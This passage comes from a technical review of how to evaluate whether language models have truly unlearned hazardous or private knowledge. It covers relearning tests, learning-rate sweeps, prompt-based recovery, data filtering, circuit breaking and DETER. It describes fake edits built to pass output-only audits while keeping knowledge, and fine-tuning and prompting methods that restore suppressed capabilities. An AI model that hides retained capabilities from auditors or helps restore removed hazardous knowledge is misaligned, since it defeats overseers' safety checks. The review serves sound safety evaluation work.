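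Tiwary and colleagues' own method first trains the edited model to widen the audit gap. The original model then drafts each answer, and the gap between the two models determines which drafts are rejected. This improved the average scores for forgetting and auditing on both TOFU and MUSE, but every answer still comes from the original weights. The method could suit a company that must stop a service from disclosing someone's data, but it would suppress a hazardous capability rather than remove it. They warn against using it on models with public weights. They also accept that even retraining from scratch can't prove deletion to an outside observer.

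An audit that finds no difference is also inconclusive, because the auditor can't tell whether the deletion failed or there was little to delete. Ye compared ten originals with ten references in each of 100 settings and measured the gap between their average losses, in units of the variation between training runs. The gap ranged from −0.4 to 14.0 and was below 2 in 17% of the settings. Where the original had memorised little, even exact deletion made almost no measurable difference.

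More questions don't always help with this, because related questions share errors. Ye's stock forecasts overlapped in time, and treating them as independent typically made the evidence look 1.9 times as strong as it was. Treating WMDP questions about the same branch of biology as independent could cause a similar error.

Even an evaluator who has the reference can't rule out suppression from answers alone. Yang and Yeung built a fake edit that left the original's knowledge intact and subtracted 10 from the raw scores of the tokens in the forgotten answers. In 12 of the 45 cells, the fake passed every test that used only the model's outputs, including the comparison with the reference. To catch it in those cells, an evaluator would have to examine the weights or train the model further and see how quickly the facts return. Another fake sent any question that named a forgotten subject to the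 starting model and everything else to the original, and it passed the test for residual knowledge in 10 cells.

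## Testing whether the removed capability comes back

Yang and Yeung's fake edit sometimes passed every test of its outputs, even though the original model's knowledge was still in the weights. A relearning test can expose this kind of suppression.

As Deeb and Roger argued, recovery means little without a baseline. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, show that some tests add so much new information that they re-teach the model. The evaluator should therefore give the retrained reference the same training and measure how much sooner the edited model recovers. If $a_m(b)$ is the accuracy of model $m$ after $b$ training steps, the edited model's head start is

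$$a_{\text{edited}}(b)-a_{\text{reference}}(b).$$

These invented figures show how it could change during a test:

| Training steps | Edited model | Retrained reference | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| 50 | 55% | 27% | 28 points |
| 500 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 20,000 | 62% | 62% | 0 points |

The head start after 50 steps shows that the edit had suppressed the capability rather than removed it. Comparing the models only before training or after 20,000 steps would not reveal this.

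### What the test trains on

An evaluator can train the edited model and the reference model on the forgotten material, on independent facts about the same subject, or on harmless text. Training on the forgotten material imitates an attacker who already has some of it, but it also teaches the reference model the most. The tests by Deeb and Roger and by Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem by using independent facts. These facts give the reference model practice with the question format but no help with the answers, so any further improvement in the edited model must come from knowledge still in its weights. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) calls Deeb and Roger's results definitive proof that the edits had not removed the facts.

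The choice of data can decide the result. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, put a retrained reference and several edited models through three relearning tests on TOFU. They measured extraction strength, which is roughly the share of a stored answer that a model can complete after seeing the beginning. These are the results for models of 3 billion parameters, averaged over three sizes of forget set:

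| Model | Before relearning | After training on retained authors | After training on forgotten authors | After training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 |
| Gradient difference | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.147 |

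Before relearning, the RMU model completed slightly less of the forgotten answers than the reference did, and its general ability was about the same (0.664 versus 0.658). Training on the forgotten authors alone raised its score on the forgotten answers only to 0.139, but training on both groups raised it to 0.755. The reference hardly improved in any of the tests, so nearly all of the RMU model's recovery came from knowledge that the edit had left in its weights.

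The training data that best tests whether a capability comes back will differ from case to case. When O'Brien and colleagues mixed harmless Wikipedia text into their biology documents, relearning did not become more effective.

Fine-tuning on harmless text alone can be a weak test. In an ordinary layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies. If harmless text leaves that activation at zero, training on that text can't change the weight. An edit to such a weight will survive any amount of harmless fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on hazardous text may still reverse it.

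Chen, Hsieh and colleagues use this reasoning in their edit, forget-retain pruning, which deletes weights whose inputs are much more active on forget text than on retain text. They accept that the argument weakens once an attacker has forget data. Their edit still came closest to the reference after relearning, at 0.147 compared with 0.082, but it lowered general ability to 0.499, far from the reference's.

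They also propose a score that predicts resistance to relearning without any further training. Let $D$ be the list of squared changes that an edit makes to the weights. Let $F$ be a list that is large for weights more active on forget text, and $R$ the corresponding list for retain text. The score is

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

For two weights with $F=(4,\,0.25)$ and $R=(0.25,\,4)$, an edit that changes only the first weight scores about 0.94. An edit that changes both weights equally scores 0, however large the changes are.

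Siddiqui had found that the distance between the original and edited weights helps predict resistance. In this study, FRAG was a better predictor. Across 30 edited models, its rank correlation with the amount of recovery was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without the models edited by forget-retain pruning, which FRAG naturally favours, the figures were −0.74 and −0.10. An older pruning method moved the weights over a hundred times as far as NPO did and still allowed more recovery. But gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU had almost the same FRAG score, close to zero, although their recovery after training on both groups ranged from 0.281 to 0.755. A developer could use FRAG to flag a doubtful edit, but would still need to run the relearning test.

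### Learning rate and optimiser

A test can also fail because each training step is too small or too large. Suppose that relearning consists of moving one weight to its best value. The loss is $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$, where $d$ is the remaining distance and $c$ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends. A step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $d$ by $1-\eta c$. The number of steps needed to cover 90% of the distance is then:

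| Learning rate | Model with curvature 1 | Model with curvature 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | 7 |
| 0.03 | 76 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 22 | Never, because each step overshoots |

With a limit of 100 steps, the first model would look resistant at a learning rate of 0.01 and the second at 0.1, but both relearn within the limit at 0.03. Since an edit can change the curvature of the loss, the best learning rate for the edited model may differ from the reference model's. A fair test compares each model's best result across a range of learning rates.

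In the test that Rosati and colleagues used for SpecDef, the highest of the five learning rates was thirty times the lowest, and runs that never passed 60% stopped after about 510 steps. Here are the results at three of the rates for some of the edits to Llama-3.1-8B:

| Edit | Starting accuracy | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.000005 | Learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | Passed in 126 steps | Passed in 66 steps |
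| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 44.4% after 510 steps | 223 steps on average, but not every run passed | Passed in 70 steps |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 steps | Passed in 66 steps | Passed in 40 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | Passed in 40 steps | Passed in 30 steps |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 300 steps on average, but not every run passed | Passed in 33 steps | Passed in 23 steps |

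TAR is an edit designed to withstand fine-tuning. At the lowest rate it seemed to work almost perfectly, since 510 steps raised accuracy by less than two points. At five times that rate, the model recovered the capability in 126 steps. A developer who had tested only the lowest rate would have concluded that TAR, gradient difference and NPO all worked. Rosati and colleagues conclude that existing ways of making models resist training fail under systematic evaluation.

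The same problem can exaggerate how well a retrained reference resists relearning. Rosati and colleagues note that the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model has an effective minimum learning rate of 0.00001. Below that rate, slow learning in the filtered model wouldn't show that filtering had removed anything. The evaluator therefore needs to confirm that an ordinary model of the same design can learn with the chosen settings.

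The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. Some optimisers adjust their steps to the estimated curvature of the loss, so an edit that only hinders ordinary gradient descent might fail against them. Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef against curvature-aware optimisers and found that it slowed those too.

### The long test of the *Deep Ignorance* models

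O'Brien and colleagues ran a much longer test than earlier researchers had. They trained their filtered and edited models for two passes through WMDP's collection of biology documents, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They had made the edited models with circuit breaking, either alone or with latent adversarial training. For each model, two runs changed all the weights and two trained only LoRA adapters.

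The filtered models resisted relearning throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much training as existing edits had. A second test replaced the biology documents with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Training on these articles quickly undid both edits but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Since the articles didn't teach the filtered models the tested knowledge, the edited models must have recovered it from their own weights.

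The filtered models did worse in one test that changed activations instead of weights. O'Brien and colleagues searched for disturbances to the internal activations that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same disturbances to other questions. The disturbances worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed on the cloze test. The researchers suspect that the disturbances gave the model general tricks for choosing between options. In another of their experiments, fine-tuning filtered models on biology documents with deliberately falsified facts often raised their scores. Multiple-choice scores can therefore rise without the model gaining any correct knowledge.

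That may help explain a conflict between two studies. In Rosati and colleagues' sweep, a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model needed only about 126 steps to pass 60% at the highest learning rate, 0.00003. O'Brien and colleagues used only one rate, 0.00002, and reported resistance up to 10,000 steps. They also used versions of the questions with fewer clues in the answer options. The tests differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but the 10,000-step figure clearly depends on the test as well as the model.

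O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even that figure is low in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a full run of the test costs about $50 in computing time. They describe 10,000 steps as the number needed to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe it as a number the models withstood.

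Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies such as writing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained after filtering out toxic and harmful content. These didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a tendency doesn't require precise facts, so a model can acquire it from many kinds of text. For such a behaviour, the retrained reference model may relearn quickly, and an edited model that relearned just as quickly would still match it.

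### Why suppressed knowledge returns quickly

An edit can cancel the effect of stored knowledge without changing the weights that store it. Suppose some neurons raise the score of the right answer by 5, and an edit trains others to lower it by 5. The net effect is 0, so the model no longer favours the answer. If fine-tuning then halves the reduction, the net effect rises to 2.5 without the model learning anything about the subject.

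*Erase or Hide?* looks for this pattern by measuring how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the forgotten answer. If $h_i$ is the neuron's activation and $P$ is the probability of the answer, the contribution is approximately

$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i}.$$

The value is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it works against it. Removing the knowledge should shrink the positive contributions, but most of the edits the paper examined mainly increased the negative contributions and left much of the original support in place.

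The researchers then tested whether the knowledge would return. They edited a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget facts about celebrities that it had learned in pretraining, lowering its accuracy on those facts from 92% to a reported 0%. They fine-tuned the edited models on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the models on 1,000 unrelated instructions.

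| Edit | After a tenth of the facts | After three tenths | After unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

SSIUU, the paper's own method, is gradient difference with an added penalty that stops the negative contributions from growing, so the edit has to weaken the neurons that support the answer. Its low scores after relearning support the explanation, because the penalty targets the neurons that, according to the paper, hide knowledge.

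The smaller recoveries are harder to interpret. The procedure stops an edit when accuracy reaches 33%, the level used as chance, yet the models start the relearning test at 0%. This suggests that the test includes only questions the edited model got wrong. If so, any change that made the model guess differently could raise its score to about a third, and no result in the last column is meaningfully higher than that. The recoveries of 48% to 76% are too large for this explanation. The study had no retrained reference, which could have shown whether the smaller recoveries came from different guesses.

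A report by the business magazine Inc. Russia describes similar findings from researchers at Anthropic. They studied 23 edited models that appeared to have lost knowledge of cybersecurity. In 14 of them, the right answer was still more probable than the wrong ones on most questions the model could answer before the edit. The researchers partly restored the knowledge by changing a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons. Some edits had stopped the model from forming the answer, and others had suppressed it near the end of processing.

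In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee describes an original model that had learned to match the reference model's outputs but still relearned the removed capability quickly. Hidden support for an answer would also explain this fast relearning.

### Recovery through prompts

Many users can't change a model's weights, but they can ask the same question in different ways. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested whether doing so recovers forgotten facts. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presents the study as evidence that a model can seem to have forgotten information that is still recoverable.

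They edited a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors. Besides NPO and RMU, they used two variants of NPO: SimNPO, which has a simpler loss, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. They then took 40 questions about two forgotten authors and rewrote them in eight styles, including role play, appeals to authority, multiple choice and sentence completion. Another language model wrote the prompts and revised the unsuccessful ones. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the stored answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

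| Model | Forget quality | Recovery, average of eight styles | Recovery, multiple choice | Recovery, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |

Forget quality, a TOFU metric, statistically compares a model with a retrained reference on ordinary questions, and the best score is 1. The unedited model's average recovery rate was 87.5%, so the edits seem to have made surprisingly little difference.

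However, Gupta and colleagues didn't report how the retrained reference responded to the same prompts, and it might have had a high recovery rate too. In their main example, the edited model correctly answers that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but a model never trained on facts about him could guess that from his name. The threshold for counting a reply as a recovery was also low. When a person checked ten replies, three of the automatic decisions were wrong, and two of those had counted plausible but false answers as recoveries. The automatic scores agreed closely with word overlap, but overlap can be high even when the crucial fact is wrong.

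Prompt style may matter less than the headline rates suggest, because direct prompts had recovery rates of 77.5% to 82.5%, about as high as most of the more elaborate ones. Part of the contrast with the good forget-quality scores may therefore come from measuring recovery rate instead of forget quality. The reference's recovery rate on these prompts would show how much.

Translating the questions into seven languages gave a recovery rate of only 2.95% (33 of 1,116 attempts). The researchers warn against comparing this directly with the other rates, because they scored these replies by word overlap. Arabic and Hindi both had a rate of zero, but if the replies were compared with the stored English answers, even a correct reply in either language would have shared almost no words with them.

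Whether one edited model revealed an answer only weakly predicted whether another would, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.29. If the failures of NPO and AltPO were independent, both edits would fail on about 55% of the prompts, compared with roughly 73% and 75% for each alone. However, noise in the automatic scoring could explain some of the apparent independence, and the study did not test a model with both edits.

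Other prompt tests have found less recovery. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports that placing related questions and answers before each test question generally failed to restore the removed knowledge and sometimes lowered scores further. The added questions and answers did restore a substantial amount of the biology knowledge removed with ELM.

*Divergence Decoding* (2026) compares its method with retraining, which the Microsoft study does not do. Its benchmark samples several answers to the same question and checks whether any of them reveals the forgotten information. If each answer has a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of 50 answers does is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. But a retrained model that guesses correctly 2% of the time would have the same chance. On TOFU, the distilled version of the paper's method matched the retrained model, which is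 stronger evidence of removal than a low recovery rate would be.

### How durable filtering itself is

Matching the retrained reference doesn't guarantee that a capability will be hard to restore, because the reference itself may relearn it easily. Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, found this in models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text.

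Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting hidden parts of viral sequences, while their average loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, also became less accurate at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and the rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory results fell by 0.124.

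The researchers then trained the filtered models on the proteins they had left out, until each model matched an unfiltered one of the same size. The table shows how much computation this took for the slowest group of viral proteins. One exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations.

| Model size | Computation needed to recover |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million parameters | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs |
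| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |

Recovery cost only $47 to $79 in computing time, even for the largest model. At every model size, it took fewer than 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. The largest models lost a little of their ability on other proteins, but far less than they regained on viral ones.

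Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grows with model size, contrary to what Rathi and Radford found in text models. Larger models improved more with each training step, but filtering had left them further behind their unfiltered counterparts, and the wider gap outweighed the faster learning.

Their figures support this only up to 650 million parameters. Between 150 million and 650 million, the computation rose at least ninefold, much more than model size did. The 3-billion-parameter model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, compared with 4.1 to 4.6 for the 650-million one, but it also uses 4.1 times as much computation per token. Dividing its total by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9 exaFLOPs, a range that includes the smaller model's, so it may have needed no more tokens. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, for fewer steps than the original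 ESM-2 models whose design they copied.

Another experiment shows why both models need the same further training. The researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using laboratory data on non-viral proteins only. The correlation between its predictions and results on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which still scored 0.091 higher than the filtered one, so the gap had narrowed by only about a fifth.

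The estimates of under $80 leave out the cost of finding suitable data. This is reasonable for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but hazardous text may be harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect good data to become a greater obstacle for attackers than computation. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data as well as to the models, because their models needed sequences from a viral family to predict that family well.

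## Adding edits to a model trained on filtered data

Filtering the training data makes a capability harder to restore by further training, but it doesn't protect against a user who already has the relevant document and pastes it into the prompt. A developer who wants the safest possible model may therefore need to edit even a model retrained on filtered data.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

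Language models can use information in a prompt without any change to their weights, an ability known as in-context learning. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that this limits what any removal method can achieve. If someone puts the forgotten knowledge in the prompt, the model can behave as if it had never forgotten it. The paper concludes that even exact unlearning is not enough, and that developers will also need to filter content while the model is in use. A search tool creates the same problem when the user doesn't have the knowledge, because the model can find it.

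The reference model may also have learned some of the hazardous material, either from permitted science or from passages the filter missed. Rathi and Radford recall that researchers working on early language models got basic French out of a model whose training data seemed to contain none. The model probably learned it from stray French text, since it could hardly have deduced French from English.

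Using information from the prompt is sometimes desirable, and *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) treats it as an ability that an edit should preserve. If a model has forgotten an invented author and a user supplies a passage about him, the model should still be able to answer questions about the passage. Ordinary forget losses damage this ability because they penalise the forgotten words wherever they occur. The paper adds a third term to the usual forget and retain losses. This term keeps the edited model's answers close to the original model's whenever the prompt contains the forgotten fact.

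Like the edited model, the retrained reference can still use a fact it never learned if the fact appears in the prompt. An edit that preserves this ability is closer to the target for a private detail or an invented author, but for a hazardous subject that ability leaves part of the danger in place.

### Filtering combined with circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues measured this danger with a new test. They took 1,000 abstracts from WMDP's collection of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They intended the questions to be answerable by an expert who hadn't seen the paper, and to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The model sees only the question in the closed-book version and also sees the abstract in the open-book version, which simulates a search tool finding exactly the right page.

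The filtered model scored close to chance on the closed-book test and almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small gap arose because the best answers draw on background knowledge as well as the text. This is plausible because they asked Claude for questions that require both.

The researchers then applied circuit breaking to the filtered models, with and without latent adversarial training. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's activations when the model processes hazardous text, so it can work whether the knowledge comes from the weights or the prompt. The filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer the biology questions, even when an abstract in the prompt contained the answer.

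The two methods also differed on the other tests:

| Test | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract in the prompt | Little protection | Strong protection | Strong protection |
| 16 solved examples in the prompt | Some protection | Better than filtering | Better than filtering |
| Disturbed activations, multiple choice | Weak protection | Better, with latent adversarial training | Better than filtering |
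| Fine-tuning | Strong protection | Fails quickly | Strong, perhaps slightly better than filtering |
| Fine-tuning, then abstract in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The solved examples were other biology questions with their answers, which can show a model how to approach the test without giving it the knowledge for the next question. Filtering did better than circuit breaking against prompts built by an automated search for a string of characters that would raise the model's score. It also did better against disturbed activations when the model had to score each answer separately. Neither method was therefore better against every attack that did not change the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues describe the two as complementary.

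The important exception is in the last row of the table, where no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test. This is probably because each method protects against only one half of the attack. Fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, as it did even when the training text was harmless, and filtering does not stop the model from using the abstract. Someone who can change the weights needs only enough training to undo the edit, much less than it would take to teach the model the subject.

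O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little in such a case, because a person with the same search tool could find the document directly. This is a fair reply when a single abstract contains the answer. It is less convincing for a capable model that can explain a difficult paper or combine several, abilities the test doesn't measure.

They also see a use for the filtered model's ability to understand information in its prompt that it didn't learn in training. A developer that keeps its weights private could give trusted users a version connected to a database of sensitive biology, and give everyone else the same model without the database. The developer would presumably have to leave circuit breaking out of the trusted version, since it would stop the model from using the database.

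For tendencies, editing the model may matter more than filtering its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested the other team's toxicity-filtered model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and found that solved examples in the prompt drew harmful answers from it more easily than from its unfiltered counterpart. Circuit breaking was effective on both. These models are small, and the researchers caution against assuming that large ones would behave the same way.

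### Training on false documents

Developers could also teach false information to a model trained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues reasoned that if ignorance makes a model resist fine-tuning, false beliefs might make it resist even more. The idea had some support, because Anthropic's alignment team had already changed a model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote WMDP's biology documents in two ways. The subtle version replaced figures, names and technical terms with plausible but incorrect ones that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The crude version changed the text radically and filled it with references to high-school cell biology. Each version was mixed into the annealing phase of a filtered model's training.

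The false documents made the models slightly slower to learn the subject during fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, the documents gave no benefit over filtering alone and were more likely to raise the models' scores than to lower them.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary and concepts of biology to pick out likely answers without knowing the facts. They also suspect that the falsehoods were too disconnected for the models to form a belief from them. Claude rewrote each document separately, so two documents might contradict each other about the same virus, and the models would have no consistent error to learn.

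O'Brien and colleagues also trained the two 1.7-billion-parameter models on compliant but incompetent answers to harmful requests, and this was largely ineffective too. In that test the models wrote out their answers for another model to grade, so they had no answer options to choose between. This failure suggests that familiarity with biology isn't the whole explanation.

Even a successful version would have moved the model away from the retrained reference. A model with consistent false beliefs would choose the right answer less often than one that had never been trained on the subject, as model B does in the first four-option example.

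### Gradient ascent during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrain a model on filtered data, but interrupt training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting some of the documents the filter removed. They aim to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

A classifier ranks the documents in a large collection of educational web pages by how medical they are. The filter removes the highest-ranked documents, up to 20% of all tokens. On test documents, this threshold catches 99% of the medical ones, but less than half of what it removes is medical. The forget set includes only the highest-ranked documents that make up 5% of tokens, and 94% of the documents above that threshold are medical. The forget set is narrower because a harmless document in it trains the model against useful knowledge, while a harmless document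 removed by the filter is only missing from the training data.

After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent. In the simplest form, with $\eta$ as the current learning rate and $\ell$ as the prediction loss on a batch from the forget set $S$, the step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;S).$$

The multiplier $c$ was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation. The optimiser keeps a running record of past gradients. DETER needs a separate record for each kind of step, which increases memory use by a third to a half.

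After each gradient ascent step, 50 ordinary training steps can repair the damage to other subjects. They do little to restore the model's medical capability because the data are filtered.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. They counted the tokens it needed to predict unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For each model they used the learning rate that got there fastest. These are the results at 1.03 billion parameters. The middle columns give the loss on the correct answers to exam-style questions before fine-tuning, relative to the unfiltered model:

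| Model | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

DETER needed 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. The ratio rose with model size, even though the largest model had the weaker setting. It was 3 at 113 million parameters, 4 at 224 million and 14 at 521 million.

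The RMU row is a fair test of whether the timing matters, because RMU starts from the filtered model and uses the same amount of medical text, but only after pretraining has finished. RMU raised the loss on medical questions more than DETER did, yet the model needed only about 50% more fine-tuning than the filtered one. At 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi also tried gradient ascent after pretraining, with a term to protect general ability. This increased the fine-tuning required by 6%, whereas gradient ascent during pretraining increased it more than thirteenfold.

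A large initial loss was also a poor guide to resistance within DETER. In a 113-million-parameter model, the loss on PubMed text rose by 10.99 when the ordinary and ascent steps shared one optimiser record, compared with 0.47 when they had separate records. Both versions needed about the same amount of fine-tuning, because nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within a few steps. Sharing the record also severely damaged the model's knowledge of biology, raising the loss there by 25.60, compared with 0.57 for separate records.

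### How much resistance DETER adds

The 20-fold increase looks small in absolute terms. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after two or three steps, and the DETER model did so after about 51 steps, or 2.09 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that this is only 0.010% of what the model saw in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models stayed below their unfiltered model through about 10,000 steps of roughly similar size.

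Much of this difference probably comes from the measure. Predicting PubMed text well requires knowing the style and vocabulary of research papers as well as medicine, and the filtered billion-parameter model started only 0.21 behind the unfiltered one. At 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi also tested each model on the medical questions when it caught up on PubMed text. The filtered model's loss on them was still 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, slightly worse than before fine-tuning.

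The DETER model's loss on the medical questions was 2.32 above the unfiltered model's at the same point, so its advantage isn't confined to PubMed text. But its loss on general questions had also risen by then, by 0.71 compared with 0.15 for the filtered model, and some of the medical loss may reflect that wider damage. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the two largest sizes, the token-filtered models matched DETER on medical questions. DETER's advantage over token filtering, the better kind of filter, may therefore be temporary.

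Before fine-tuning, the edits had done moderate damage to retained knowledge. At the largest size, DETER raised the loss on biology questions by 0.15 more than document filtering did, about a twentieth of its additional effect on medical questions. RMU's additional effect on biology was about a fifth of its effect on medicine. Loss on general text was only 0.03 higher than with filtering alone, although performance on general questions declined more. Starting the ascent steps after 60% of pretraining made the 521-million-parameter model more resistant, at 16 times the filtered model's requirement, but did more damage to its knowledge of biology.

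It is unclear why interleaving works. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the gradient ascent steps oppose medical predictions while the ordinary training steps support useful predictions elsewhere. They leave open whether the finished model contains less medical knowledge than a filtered one or organises its knowledge in a way that slows learning. As with SpecDef, slow learning alone doesn't show which is true.

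Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi use medicine as a stand-in because small models know too little about dangerous subjects to be tested on them. But medicine is a broad subject with many web pages about it. There would probably be much less text about a hazardous subject to use in the ascent steps, and the subject might depend more heavily on science that the developer wants the model to keep. Glarou and Jaggi say their results don't establish the same trend for hazardous capabilities or larger models. They also pretrained each model only once.

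DETER also has to be in place before pretraining. RMU and gradient ascent are the obvious substitutes for a finished model, but their weak results after pretraining suggest that they don't have the same effect.

### Matching the reference and reducing the hazard

Circuit breaking and DETER both make a filtered model safer in some respects but less like the retrained reference. After circuit breaking, the model fails to use an abstract that the reference can use. The billion-parameter DETER model's loss on PubMed text was 8.04 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.21 above for the filtered model. DETER would look like a bad edit that overshot its target if it were judged by distance from the filtered model.

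Glarou and Jaggi also tried a version that aimed for something closer to a reference. Instead of using gradient ascent, they trained the model to imitate the predictions on medical text of a small model trained only on filtered data. Gradient ascent made the model harder to train for the same amount of general damage.

A relearning test can show the same divergence. An edited model usually has a head start over the reference, but the head start is negative if the model learns more slowly than the reference. Such a model would score above 1 on Lee and colleagues' robustness scale. For example, if fine-tuning brings an edited model to 80%, the reference to 50% and a model with further protection to 40%, the last one scores 1.33. It resists relearning more than the reference does, so the higher score doesn't mean it matches the reference more closely.

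These invented accuracies on a hazardous subject show how the two goals can rank models differently:

| Model | Closed-book | Open-book | Closed-book after fine-tuning | Average distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 25% | 80% | 40% | 0 points |
| A: edited model | 27% | 78% | 44% | 2.7 points |
| B: reference with circuit breaking | 25% | 30% | 40% | 16.7 points |
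| C: edited model with circuit breaking | 25% | 30% | 60% | 23.3 points |

Model A matches the reference most closely. Model B is much further from the reference, but it is safer on one test and equal on the others. Model C is safer than the reference when a user can only write prompts, but more dangerous when a user can fine-tune it. Its average distance from the reference doesn't show this difference, because the average treats a score 50 points below the reference and one 20 points above it as the same kind of error.

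A developer therefore needs to test separately whether an edit has removed the capability and whether the finished model is safe enough. The first test measures how far the edited model's scores are above or below those of a model retrained without the capability and, as with SpecDef, should be done before adding the extra layer. The second test measures only how high the finished model's scores can go, including with documents in the prompt and after fine-tuning.

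If a model trained on filtered data already has an added edit, the fairest comparison is with a reference model that has the same edit. The *Deep Ignorance* collection allows this comparison because it includes filtered and unfiltered models with the same circuit breaking. Any difference between two such models comes from the knowledge each had before circuit breaking, or from how well circuit breaking worked on each.
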